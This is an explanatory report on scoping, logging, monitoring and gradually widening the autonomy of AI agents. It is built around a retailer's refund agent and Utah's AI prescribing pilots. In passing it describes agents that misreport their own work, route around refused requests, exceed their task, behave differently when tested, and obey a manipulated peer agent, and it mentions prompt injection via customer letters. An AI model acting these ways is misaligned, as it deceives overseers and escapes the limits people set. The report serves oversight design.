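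Most of this technology already exists. NIST names OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can express detailed permissions such as the ones above. But the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that today's identity systems are still maturing and cannot deliver control as fine as people expect. A retailer with an old order database may only be able to grant access to all orders or none. It would then need a small program between the agent and the database that passes on one order at a time.

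Narrow tokens also do little to limit an agent that can reach broader ones. According to NIST, an agent with strictly limited permissions may still come across a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. Before the agent starts, the retailer should find and cancel any old credentials the agent can reach.

NIST is still developing its own guidance. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), drew more than 600 formal responses. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens. The series of posts continued in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

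### When one agent calls another

Suppose the retailer also has a shopping assistant that answers questions about products and has no access to payments. A customer persuades the assistant to ask the refund agent for 150 dollars. The refund agent, which does have access, treats the request as a legitimate instruction from another agent and pays. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy". Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because their developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind a request.

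To prevent this, a system should not accept another agent's request as proof of permission. At the time of payment, the payment system should check that the customer has an open claim and that the original authority covers the amount. Authority should also shrink at each step, so a helper that translates letters would receive only the text. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry details of the original authority along a chain of agents so that each agent can receive less authority than the one before.

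Setting an agent's scope gets harder when it deals with another organisation's agent. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars on computer equipment. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been 10,000 dollars and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller has relied on the deal, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

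A second check just before the commitment would have prevented this. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents first issue a structured statement of the terms, and that a cooling-off period follow. Both measures need the other side's agreement, which a small retailer may not get. The retailer could reasonably keep such work out of the agent's first scope and have staff claim compensation from the courier who broke the lamp.

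The retailer cannot keep customers' agents out so easily. An agent that signs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, and NIST concedes that businesses may struggle to tell them apart. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that NIST's current project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, so it will not solve this problem. Payment companies have started to make agents easier to identify. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. For refunds, it is safest to assume that any claim may come from software.

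### The refund agent's finished scope

The OCC's list of what a permitted-use statement may contain would work as a template for the record if amounts were added. The retailer's record could read as follows.

| Subject | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Claims from private customers in one country for damaged or faulty goods | The claim form, which sends everything else to staff |
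| Data | The order behind the open claim | A token for that order, valid for 30 minutes |
| Messages | Only to the contact address on the order, and never a request for a password or card number | The messaging system |
| Payments | Only to the card used for the purchase, and never more than the price paid | The payment system |
| Clerk's approval | Any refund that takes an order above 200 dollars or a customer above 300 dollars in 30 days, and every refusal | The payment system, and a queue for refusals |
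| Caps without approval | 1,000 dollars in any hour and 8,000 in a day, for all copies of the agent together | The payment system |
| Delay | Two hours before a payment leaves, with the confirmation sent afterwards | The payment and messaging systems |
| Other agents | No helpers, and no instructions from the retailer's other agents | No tools or connections for either |
| Return to full approval | Confirmed losses of 1,000 dollars in a month, or a new model | The owner, through a setting in the payment system |
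| Responsibility | The refunds manager owns the agent, and the finance director approves wider limits | Access rights to the settings |
| Expiry | Three months, unless the finance director renews it | The authorisation server, which stops issuing tokens |

The record should also state the reasons for the figures, including the trial's error rate, the assumed cost and accuracy of review, and the model the retailer tested. If clerks turn out to catch 30% of errors instead of 60%, the retailer can see which limits were based on the 60% figure.

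The row on refusals is weaker than it looks because the queue only ensures that a clerk makes every formal refusal. The agent could still tell a customer in an ordinary message that the claim is unlikely to succeed, and the customer might give up without any refusal reaching the queue. The retailer could restrict the agent to fixed wording, which would make it less helpful to customers with unusual questions, or have people read a sample of its conversations.

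## How is an agent's conduct monitored, and how well do human reviewers do?

Once the refund agent is running, the online retailer has to check whether it stays within its scope and whether that scope still makes sense. Software can record and count the agent's actions, but people still have to judge whether a particular refund was right. In recent experiments, people missed many of an agent's mistakes.

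### What a log has to record

Suppose the agent refunds $180 for a lamp, and two weeks later the accounts department notices that the returns period had ended months before the claim. The order database may have supplied the wrong delivery date, the model may have misread the policy, or the customer's letter may have contained a hidden instruction. Each cause needs a different fix, so the retailer needs a log detailed enough to reconstruct, step by step, how the agent handled the claim.

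| What to record | For the lamp claim | What the retailer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, the time and the copy of the agent | Claim 4417, at 14:02, copy 7 | Whether the same copy made other mistakes |
| The versions of the model, instructions and limits | The model installed on 3 May, with the gate at 200 dollars | Whether an update caused the error |
| Everything the agent read | The order record, letter and photograph, as they were at 14:02 | Whether the data was wrong or someone had tampered with it |
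| Each request to a tool, and the reply | A request for 180 dollars, and a confirmation of payment | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Each decision by the software that enforces limits | Allowed, because the order total was below 200 dollars | Whether the limits worked |
| Any human approval | None here; otherwise the clerk, what the clerk saw and how long the clerk took | Whether anyone really checked |
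| The later outcome | A reversal by the accounts department | The agent's true error rate |

The payment system and the other tools should write these entries, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had an agent order food online. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart held only two.

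Approval records need the same care. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a person approves differs from the one the agent carries out. If the retailer logs both the request on the clerk's screen and the payment that followed, software can compare them. Because each system keeps its own log, every entry about a claim needs that claim's number. The agent must not be able to edit any of the entries.

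### Signs that a scope no longer fits

The retailer can use a log entry to understand an individual mistake. To learn whether the agent's overall scope is still appropriate, it has to count events over time and compare the counts with those from a normal month.

Refused attempts are the first thing to count. Suppose the payment system normally blocks five requests a month to refund a different card, and then blocks 60 in a week. The limit has worked each time, so no money has been lost. But a new model may have started to look for ways round the limit, fraudsters may have found the agent, or a bank may have replaced thousands of customers' cards. Someone has to read the cases to find out which. What the agent does after a refusal also matters. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several of an agent's requests, and the agent then carried on by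 another route. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

The escalation rate is the share of cases that go to a clerk, and the override rate is the share of those in which the clerk rejects the agent's proposal. About 3% of the retailer's refunds exceed the 200-dollar gate. If that rises to 8% because the shop has started selling furniture, the gate may be too low for the new goods, even though the agent is no worse. A rise in the override rate is more likely to mean the agent has become less accurate or the claims have become harder.

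Overrides can fall because of a change in the clerks, such as fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that organisations track how acceptance rates change as reviewers tire. If the retailer assigns claims at random and a clerk rejects 4% of them in the first hour of a shift but 1% in the last, better claims are unlikely to explain the drop.

Growth in volume alone can push losses over a limit. With the gate in place and an error rate of 0.5%, the retailer expects to lose 820 dollars a month on 5,000 refunds. On 6,500 similar refunds, it would expect to lose 1,066 dollars, above its tolerance of 1,000.

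New kinds of task are the hardest to count, because they may not trigger any limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed the task it was given. For example, the refund agent might start advising customers on rewiring their lamps. It is allowed to send messages, and the payment system would have nothing to block. The retailer could use software to sort conversations by subject and have a clerk read any that don't fit an expected subject.

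### What NIST found missing

On 9 March, NIST (2026) released AI 800-4, a report on the wider state of monitoring. The report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories and lists the gaps (neglected areas) and barriers (known obstacles) in each.

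| Category | Gaps and barriers | How they could affect the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Setting baselines and thresholds, comparing models, detecting drift, finding correct answers to check against, tracking results over time | It may learn that a photograph was fake only weeks later, if ever |
| Operations | Logs scattered across systems, and indirect costs | Nobody adds up the hours clerks spend repairing failed payments |
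| Human factors | Little research on how people and AI systems affect each other, little insight into who users are and what they intend, neglected usage data, and the burden of collecting feedback | Customers learn which wording gets a refund |
| Security | Detecting deceptive behaviour | The agent behaves better in tests than at work |
| Compliance | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service, and complicated, changing rules | Consumer law changes and the agent's instructions do not |
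| Large-scale impacts | Few measures of benefit to people, incident records that miss widely spread harm, and the unknown effects of models that anyone can download | Thousands of customers each lose five dollars, and none complains |

Other problems affect all six categories. Organisations have no trusted guidelines for choosing methods and tools, they share little information about incidents, and outsiders can see little of how models work. New versions arrive faster than people can adapt their checks, and qualified staff are scarce and expensive. Detailed monitoring can also invade privacy, because a log detailed enough to reconstruct every claim contains customers' addresses and photographs.

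The workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds", meaning distances from the baseline at which an organisation must review or correct a system. Rao and colleagues report this but do not supply any. The participants also raised Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the refunds manager's bonus depended on a low escalation rate, the manager could earn it by having the agent stop escalating cases.

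AI 800-4 records what practitioners find difficult about monitoring but does not establish how often monitoring fails. Participants expected only unhappy people to answer automatic surveys. This matters to the retailer because customers who wrongly lose a claim may complain, but those who receive money they were not owed have good reason to keep quiet. The retailer therefore has to look for overpayments itself, since complaints will not reveal them.

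### How many cases to check

Software can compare every refund with the price paid, so the retailer does not need to sample refunds for that check. But people have to judge whether a photograph shows a broken lamp, and they cannot look at all 5,000.

If a share p of the agent's decisions is wrong and a clerk examines n of them chosen at random, the chance that all n are correct is

(1 − p)^n.

This assumes that errors are independent and that the clerk recognises every one. The table gives the chance that a sample contains no errors.

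| True error rate | 50 cases | 300 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 4.9% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 77.8% | 22.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 74.1% | 36.8% |

A clerk who checks 50 refunds and finds no errors has little evidence that the error rate is below 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the retailer needs to check about 3/p refunds, where p is the error rate. That means 300 refunds if the rate is 1% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%. At three minutes and 1.50 dollars each, checking 300 refunds takes 15 hours and costs 450 dollars.

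The clerk will also miss some errors. If the clerk recognises a share d of them, the chance of finding none in n cases becomes (1 − pd)^n, where p is the error rate. With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is 5% if the clerk catches every error, 16% if the clerk catches 60% of them, and 31% if the clerk catches 39%.

A change in the error rate is harder to detect than a single error. The retailer expects 0.5% of refunds to be wrong, or 1.5 errors in a monthly sample of 300. If the rate doubles, it should expect three. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever a perfect reviewer finds three or more errors in a month. The chance of a false alarm in a normal month is about 19%, and the chance of missing a doubling in the month after it happens is 42%. Pooling three months of samples and setting the alarm at eight errors cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 9% and raises the chance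 of detecting the doubling to 68%, but the retailer has to wait three months for the result. This trade-off is one reason deviation thresholds are difficult to set. A small shop may never have enough cases for a threshold that is both quick and reliable.

The retailer can do better by looking where it expects trouble. Suppose that a fraud ring makes 20 of the 4,850 refunds that fall below the gate. A random sample of 300 would miss all 20 about 28% of the time. If the retailer suspects new customers who claim slightly less than 200 dollars, and only 200 refunds fit that description, a sample of 50 from this group would miss the ring less than 1% of the time. But it would say nothing about the other 4,650, so the retailer needs a random sample as well. (A clean sample is also part of the case for giving an agent more freedom, but there the retailer needs stronger evidence than the absence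 of an alarm.)

### Why good agents make poor reviewers

Psychologists were studying how people supervise machines long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, a person must still step in when it fails, but no longer gets the practice needed to do so. Later research on complacency and automation bias found that people watch a reliable machine less closely and may accept its advice instead of looking for evidence themselves.

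An improvement in the agent can therefore make the retailer's clerks less effective at catching its mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and that the clerks, who now see fewer mistakes, catch 20% of them instead of 60%. The share of refunds that are wrong and get past a clerk is 0.4% both before and after the change. The retailer therefore cannot assume that a more accurate agent will reduce the number of wrong refunds that get past its clerks.

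Ben Green applied this evidence to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. Such policies can then make matters worse, because they lend legitimacy to a flawed algorithm and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the person overseeing it. Green recommends that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to public review.

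Green wrote about government decisions such as risk scores, and a shop has no public review to submit to, but the demand for evidence applies well to shops too. Human review is still useful, since a clerk who catches a third of the errors prevents a third of the losses. But it is a mistake to plan as if the clerk caught nearly all errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

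### Experiments with people who supervise agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment, in which 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two. The silent defects passed the checks, and participants could find them only by reading the code closely or devising a further test. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

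Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they failed to resolve, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a success, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have helped identify the misses. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

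Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents. The self-described beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and the advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Results also varied by task, from 8% to 75%, so a retailer cannot assume that its own clerks would catch 39% of errors. Two-thirds of the tasks in the experiment contained some kind of defect, and a clerk who sees one wrong refund in 200 has much less reason to stay alert than the participants did.

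Seeing a check fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, though Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty.

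Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better display would help people catch an agent's errors. They ran three small studies of an agent that browses the web, with 12 participants in each. In the first, participants used an existing display that listed the agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had taken a reasonable approach.

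A clear display also does not help if it omits information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* argues that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action. A clerk who sees a request for 95 dollars has no reason to refuse it unless they know that the agent has already paid 285 dollars on the same order.

### Asking about everything, or only about some things

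If people tire of constant requests for permission, asking them less often should make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways of asking on 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

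| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, on every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model, which refers some actions to the participant | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The participant's own rules (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Receiving fewer requests did not make participants stricter. The second group's results are the most useful to the retailer because the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who still approved nearly half of them. This shows that referring the right cases to a person is not enough to prevent such actions.

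The third group had the best chance to decide in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, 133 did so because a participant approved them at the time. The 67% may partly reflect who answered the requests, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action received no requests about it, which left the more permissive participants to answer. That cannot explain the whole difference, since the third group also blocked the fewest actions overall.

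Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as overreach but many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls from 40% to 32% in the first group and from 67% to 61% in the third. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake, and Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended. A clerk with a written returns policy has a firmer standard than a person deciding what they want an assistant to do.

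### From approving to watching

Outside the lab, many people stop approving each action. The largest source of evidence is Anthropic's early-2026 study of autonomy in practice. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* describes the study as covering millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the company's API. Experienced users in the study automatically approved every action about twice as often as users with fewer than 50 sessions, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

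Long unattended runs remained rare. The longest turns nearly doubled in length within a few months, but Anthropic found that turn length was stable at nearly every percentile below the 99th. It attributes this stability partly to the arrival of many new users, who give the agent less freedom.

The experienced users may trust the agent too much, or they may have found a better way to supervise it. Anthropic sees a "steady accumulation of trust", and adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just be changing a setting they never liked. Watching the agent may even be a better use of their time than approving requests without reading them.

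However, the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of continued attention than it seems. New users who approve every step can stop a mistake by refusing it, so they have little need to interrupt, while users who have switched off approval requests can stop one only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise even if experienced users caught the same number of mistakes as new users, or fewer. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who chose to keep using the product, probably because it worked well for them.

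Other evidence points to fatigue. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because every report concerns a failure, these numbers do not measure how often automatic approval goes well.

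Resilient Cyber reports that Claude Code's users approve 93% of requests, but careful and careless reviewers could both produce that figure. To tell which, an experiment would have to assign some users to approve requests and others to watch, plant the same errors for both groups, and count how many each group stopped. None of the experiments described above did this.

For now, it is safest to rely on monitoring only where a reviewer could still act in time. By that test, monitoring suits much of a programmer's work and the retailer's small refunds, but not the retailer's messages to customers.

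### Checking the checkers

The retailer can measure its clerks' catch rate by planting false claims in their queue. The payment system must recognise these claims and never pay them, and the clerks should know about the tests. If they catch 30 of 50 planted claims, their true catch rate probably lies between 46% and 72%. That is precise enough to check whether the 60% the retailer assumed for the 200-dollar gate was fair. Planted claims may also keep clerks alert, if the short-lived effect of a visible failure in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment holds for refunds. The test will overstate the catch rate if planted claims are easier to spot than real fraud, so the retailer should model them on past fraud that got through.

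Many organisations add a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and reasoning and flags anything suspicious. This monitor can read every conversation without tiring. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. A monitor that works well on the retailer's current model may therefore miss more after the supplier's next upgrade, so the retailer should retest the monitor with planted errors after each upgrade. The retailer should also keep the payment system's caps and records in place alongside the monitor.

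## What evidence justifies giving an agent more freedom?

An organisation has good reason to give an agent more freedom once people have checked enough of its decisions. Those decisions must be of the same type and made by the same system, and an undetected error must do limited harm. The number of checks needed depends on how much harm an error could do. Eighty cases without an error could justify ending the review of 40-dollar refunds, but it takes about 30,000 such cases to show that a serious error happens less than once in 10,000.

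The online retailer has to weigh such evidence when the refund agent's three-month scope expires. The agent pays refunds of up to 200 dollars by itself, and a clerk approves larger ones. The finance director can renew the scope unchanged or raise the limit, perhaps to 300 dollars.

### Four stages from proposing to acting alone

Under staged autonomy, an organisation withdraws human review in steps and takes each step only when the agent has met a condition. The table shows a sequence that would suit the retailer.

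| Stage | Who does what | What the retailer learns | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose only | The agent drafts a decision, and a clerk decides and pays | How often the agent and the clerk disagree | Few serious disagreements in a number of cases fixed beforehand |
| Act with approval | The agent pays once a clerk says yes | Whether the right sum reaches the right card | Clerks catch most planted errors and find few real ones |
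| Act with review afterwards | The agent pays at once, and a clerk checks every case later | How the agent and the customers behave when nobody checks first | Clerks find mistakes in time to undo them, and losses stay within the limit |
| Act with sampled review | A clerk checks a random share of cases | Whether the error rate is changing | None, because the sampling continues |

The propose-only stage gives the best evidence if the clerk decides before seeing the agent's draft. A clerk who reads the draft first may go along with it out of automation bias, and the retailer would then count that agreement as evidence of the agent's accuracy.

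The biggest step is from approving actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, because mistakes then take effect before anyone sees them. Reviewing afterwards suits actions that people can reverse or that do harm slowly, such as the retailer's delayed payments but not its messages.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe a similar path from assisted agents to "governed autonomy". They want decisions to move an agent up to be based on demonstrated reliability rather than assumed readiness, but they don't specify an error rate or number of cases. Their example of an agent that answers customers' email illustrates the path but doesn't test it. Zheng and colleagues add that the steps should be reversible, so that an organisation can lower an agent's level without reassessing its capabilities.

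### The acne pilot in Utah

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period.

The company's app is available to adults in Utah. The system works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It can choose only from pre-approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. These limits apply at every stage, however well the system performs.

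For the first 100 patients, a licensed physician approves each prescription before it goes out. The system then prescribes by itself, and a physician reviews its decisions every day. This second stage covers 500 patients according to ASCO AI in Oncology, but according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) it ends at the 500th patient, which would make it 400. Finally, physicians check a sample of prescriptions once a week.

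The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the methods and safety protocol in its proposal. The company may not use the agreement for anything else, and every party must sign any change to the proposal. The company is responsible for monitoring the system, and its terms of service may not limit its liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement by the state.

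ASCO AI in Oncology gives the number of patients in the first two stages but no error rate that would stop the pilot from advancing. The number of patients alone would be a poor condition for advancing, because a system that made ten serious errors in 100 patients would finish the stage as quickly as one that made none.

By early December 2026, two months into the pilot, no results appeared to be public. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but that figure dates from before the launch. Even good results would not settle every legal question. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive only its own rules, not federal ones, and asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

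Utah is also considering a law that would treat the stages very differently. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft of 24 November under which "meaningful review" means that a licensed provider evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. A review would not count if it covered only a sample, came afterwards, let the output go ahead unless a clinician stopped it, or gave the clinician too little time to judge. Clinical AI that acts without meaningful review could operate only under an agreement like Nolla's. The distinction is useful because a check made after the patient has the cream produces evidence about the system but may come too late to protect that patient.

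### What 100 or 500 clean cases show

Suppose that physicians find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 patients. The system may be perfect, or it may have been lucky. Setting the sampling formula (1 − p)^n, the chance of n clean cases at an error rate of p, equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound.

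| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors in the next 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

So after 100 clean cases, a physician cannot rule out that the system harms three patients in 100. Those cases may still be enough to begin daily review, if someone can reach a patient before a wrong cream does much damage. After 500 clean cases the bound is 0.6%. If the pilot reviews 600 patients in all, it is 0.5%, so the difference between the two accounts hardly matters. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 within the pilot's year, physicians would have to review about 82 patients every day and find no errors.

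The company also has to define a serious error beforehand. If clinicians disagree with 4% of recommendations, the chance of 100 cases without a disagreement is below 2%, but many disagreements will be about which of two suitable creams is better. The definition should cover serious errors such as prescribing an ingredient to which the patient is allergic or treating a different disease as acne. While physicians approve each prescription, they should record these errors even though they have prevented the harm.

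One serious error in 500 cases raises the bound from 0.6% to 0.95%, and it takes about 290 more cases without a serious error to bring it back to 0.6%. With one error in n cases, the bound is about 4.7/n.

An organisation can also mislead itself by restarting a trial after a failure. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing a trial that requires 300 cases without an error. If the retailer allows four attempts, the agent has an 18% chance of passing at least one. The retailer should therefore keep the failed trials in the record, unless it has found and fixed the cause.

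### Results from Utah's prescription renewals

An older pilot in Utah shows how hard such a record can be to interpret. Since January 2026, a service called Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions from a list of about 190 medicines for long-term conditions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards.

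At launch, the company claimed that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). In state data from the pilot, physicians agreed with the system 91% of the time, rising to 97% after a secondary review (Yesil, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, 2026). The company's and the state's figures may be different measures. If the secondary review covered only cases where the first physician had disagreed with the AI, agreement could only go up, and the review would not have found mistakes that the first physician missed.

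Journalists obtained less flattering figures from the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. In 13 of the renewals under review, there were safety concerns and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If the reviews covered only renewals that the AI completed, those 13 are more than 2% of those reviewed.

Doctronic also reports no adverse events. Both statements can be true, because an unsafe renewal may do no harm, or may do harm that nobody connects with the renewal. Even if someone had noticed every adverse event, finding none in 600 renewals would mean the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.5%.

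It also matters who judges the record. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, found that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's figures for the state. Under newer agreements, the state has contracted with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). Evidence from hospitals that do not sell the product should be more convincing than the company's own.

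### Where the rule of three misleads

The calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Nolla's first patients may be young people with mild acne, while later ones include older adults with other skin conditions. Even when the group is varied, the overall result can hide poor performance on some patients. If 50 of 500 patients have dark skin and the system reads their photographs less well, the clean record for those patients covers only 50 cases, so the bound for them is about 6%, not 0.6%.

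It also assumes that cases are independent. A mistaken diagnosis would affect all five prescriptions written for one patient, so they don't count as five separate tests. Similarly, if the refund agent handles 200 claims about the same faulty batch of lamps, the retailer learns a lot about how it handles that batch but little about how it would handle claims for other products, such as kettles.

Reviewers miss some errors, which raises the upper bound on the agent's error rate. If reviewers find no errors in n cases, but would catch only a share d of any errors present, the bound is 3/(n × d) instead of 3/n. For 500 cases, it rises from 0.6% to 1% if reviewers catch 60% of errors. It rises to about 1.5% if they catch 39%, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did.

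A reviewer who has only the same information as the agent cannot detect some errors. According to an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, public documents do not show whether Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," says the article, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. Similarly, a physician who checks Nolla's prescription against the patient's answers will not learn of an allergy the patient forgot to mention. To find these errors, the company would have to ask patients some weeks later how they are.

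The hardest assumption to check is that the agent behaves the same way when nobody reviews its work. Some models can detect when they are being tested. People adapt as well: patients may learn which answers produce the cream they want, and fraudsters may wait until the clerk has gone. Cases that a person approved beforehand cannot show how the agent and its customers behave without that approval. To find out, a reviewer can check a random sample, chosen after the agent has acted and in a way that neither the agent nor the customer can predict. An organisation therefore has reason to begin by replacing prior approval with later review in only a small share of cases. The retailer could let the agent pay one in ten of the refunds between 200 and 300 dollars without approval, and compare the results with the rest.

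### What survives a change of model

A track record is evidence about the particular system that produced it. Zheng and colleagues say that reviewers should assess the model together with the software around it, the rules it works under and the people it works with. If any of these changes, part of the record may no longer apply.

| Change to the refund agent | What carries over | What needs new evidence |
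|---|---|---|
| New fixed wording for confirmations | Nearly everything | The wording |
| A new model | Tests of the caps and the payment system | How well the agent judges claims |
| A voucher tool | Part of the record on refunds | Vouchers, and whether the agent now offers them where it owes money |
| A higher approval gate | The record on smaller claims | Larger claims, and any fraud they attract |
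| Customers in a second country | Tests of the payment system | That country's law, language and typical claims |

A new model is the most common of these changes and the hardest to handle. The safest course is to discard the agent's earlier record and return to full approval, as the retailer's scope already requires. But if the supplier changes its model every four months, the agent would then spend much of its time in use under full approval.

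The retailer can shorten this period by giving the new model 500 old claims that clerks have already judged. If its decisions differ from the old model's in only ten, clerks can study those ten closely. The test is limited because old claims include no new types of fraud, and because the new model might have asked customers different questions and received different answers.

An organisation can estimate how much of its old evidence applies to a new model by counting each old case as a fraction of a new one. If each old case counts as a fifth of a new one, 500 clean old cases count as 100, and the retailer needs 400 clean new cases to restore the bound of 0.6%. If each counts as half, it needs 250. The fraction is a judgement, though replaying old claims through the new model can inform it. If the new model does badly in the replay, the right fraction is zero.

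Old evidence can also understate what agents can do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. A manager who relied on March's results in October would have kept agents from work they could do by then.

None of this helps an organisation that does not know the model has changed. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool is running, according to Nonalgorithmic. Nolla's agreement requires signatures for changes to the proposal, but whether a new model counts as a change depends on how the proposal describes the system.

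### Widening one type of action at a time

OpenAI's figures also show why a single success rate is a poor guide. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), but only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users. If the two types were equally common, the average would be 52%, and a manager who used it would give the agents too little freedom in monitoring and too much in writing code.

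Even a 79% success rate does not show that the agents should monitor runs alone. A failed task does little harm if the agent stops and reports that it is stuck, but if it overlooks a fault, the company may waste days of computing. An agent that writes good code only a quarter of the time can still be useful if automatic tests reject most of the bad code. The success rates suggest where to start giving agents more freedom, but the organisation still has to consider how much harm each failure would do and whether anyone would notice it.

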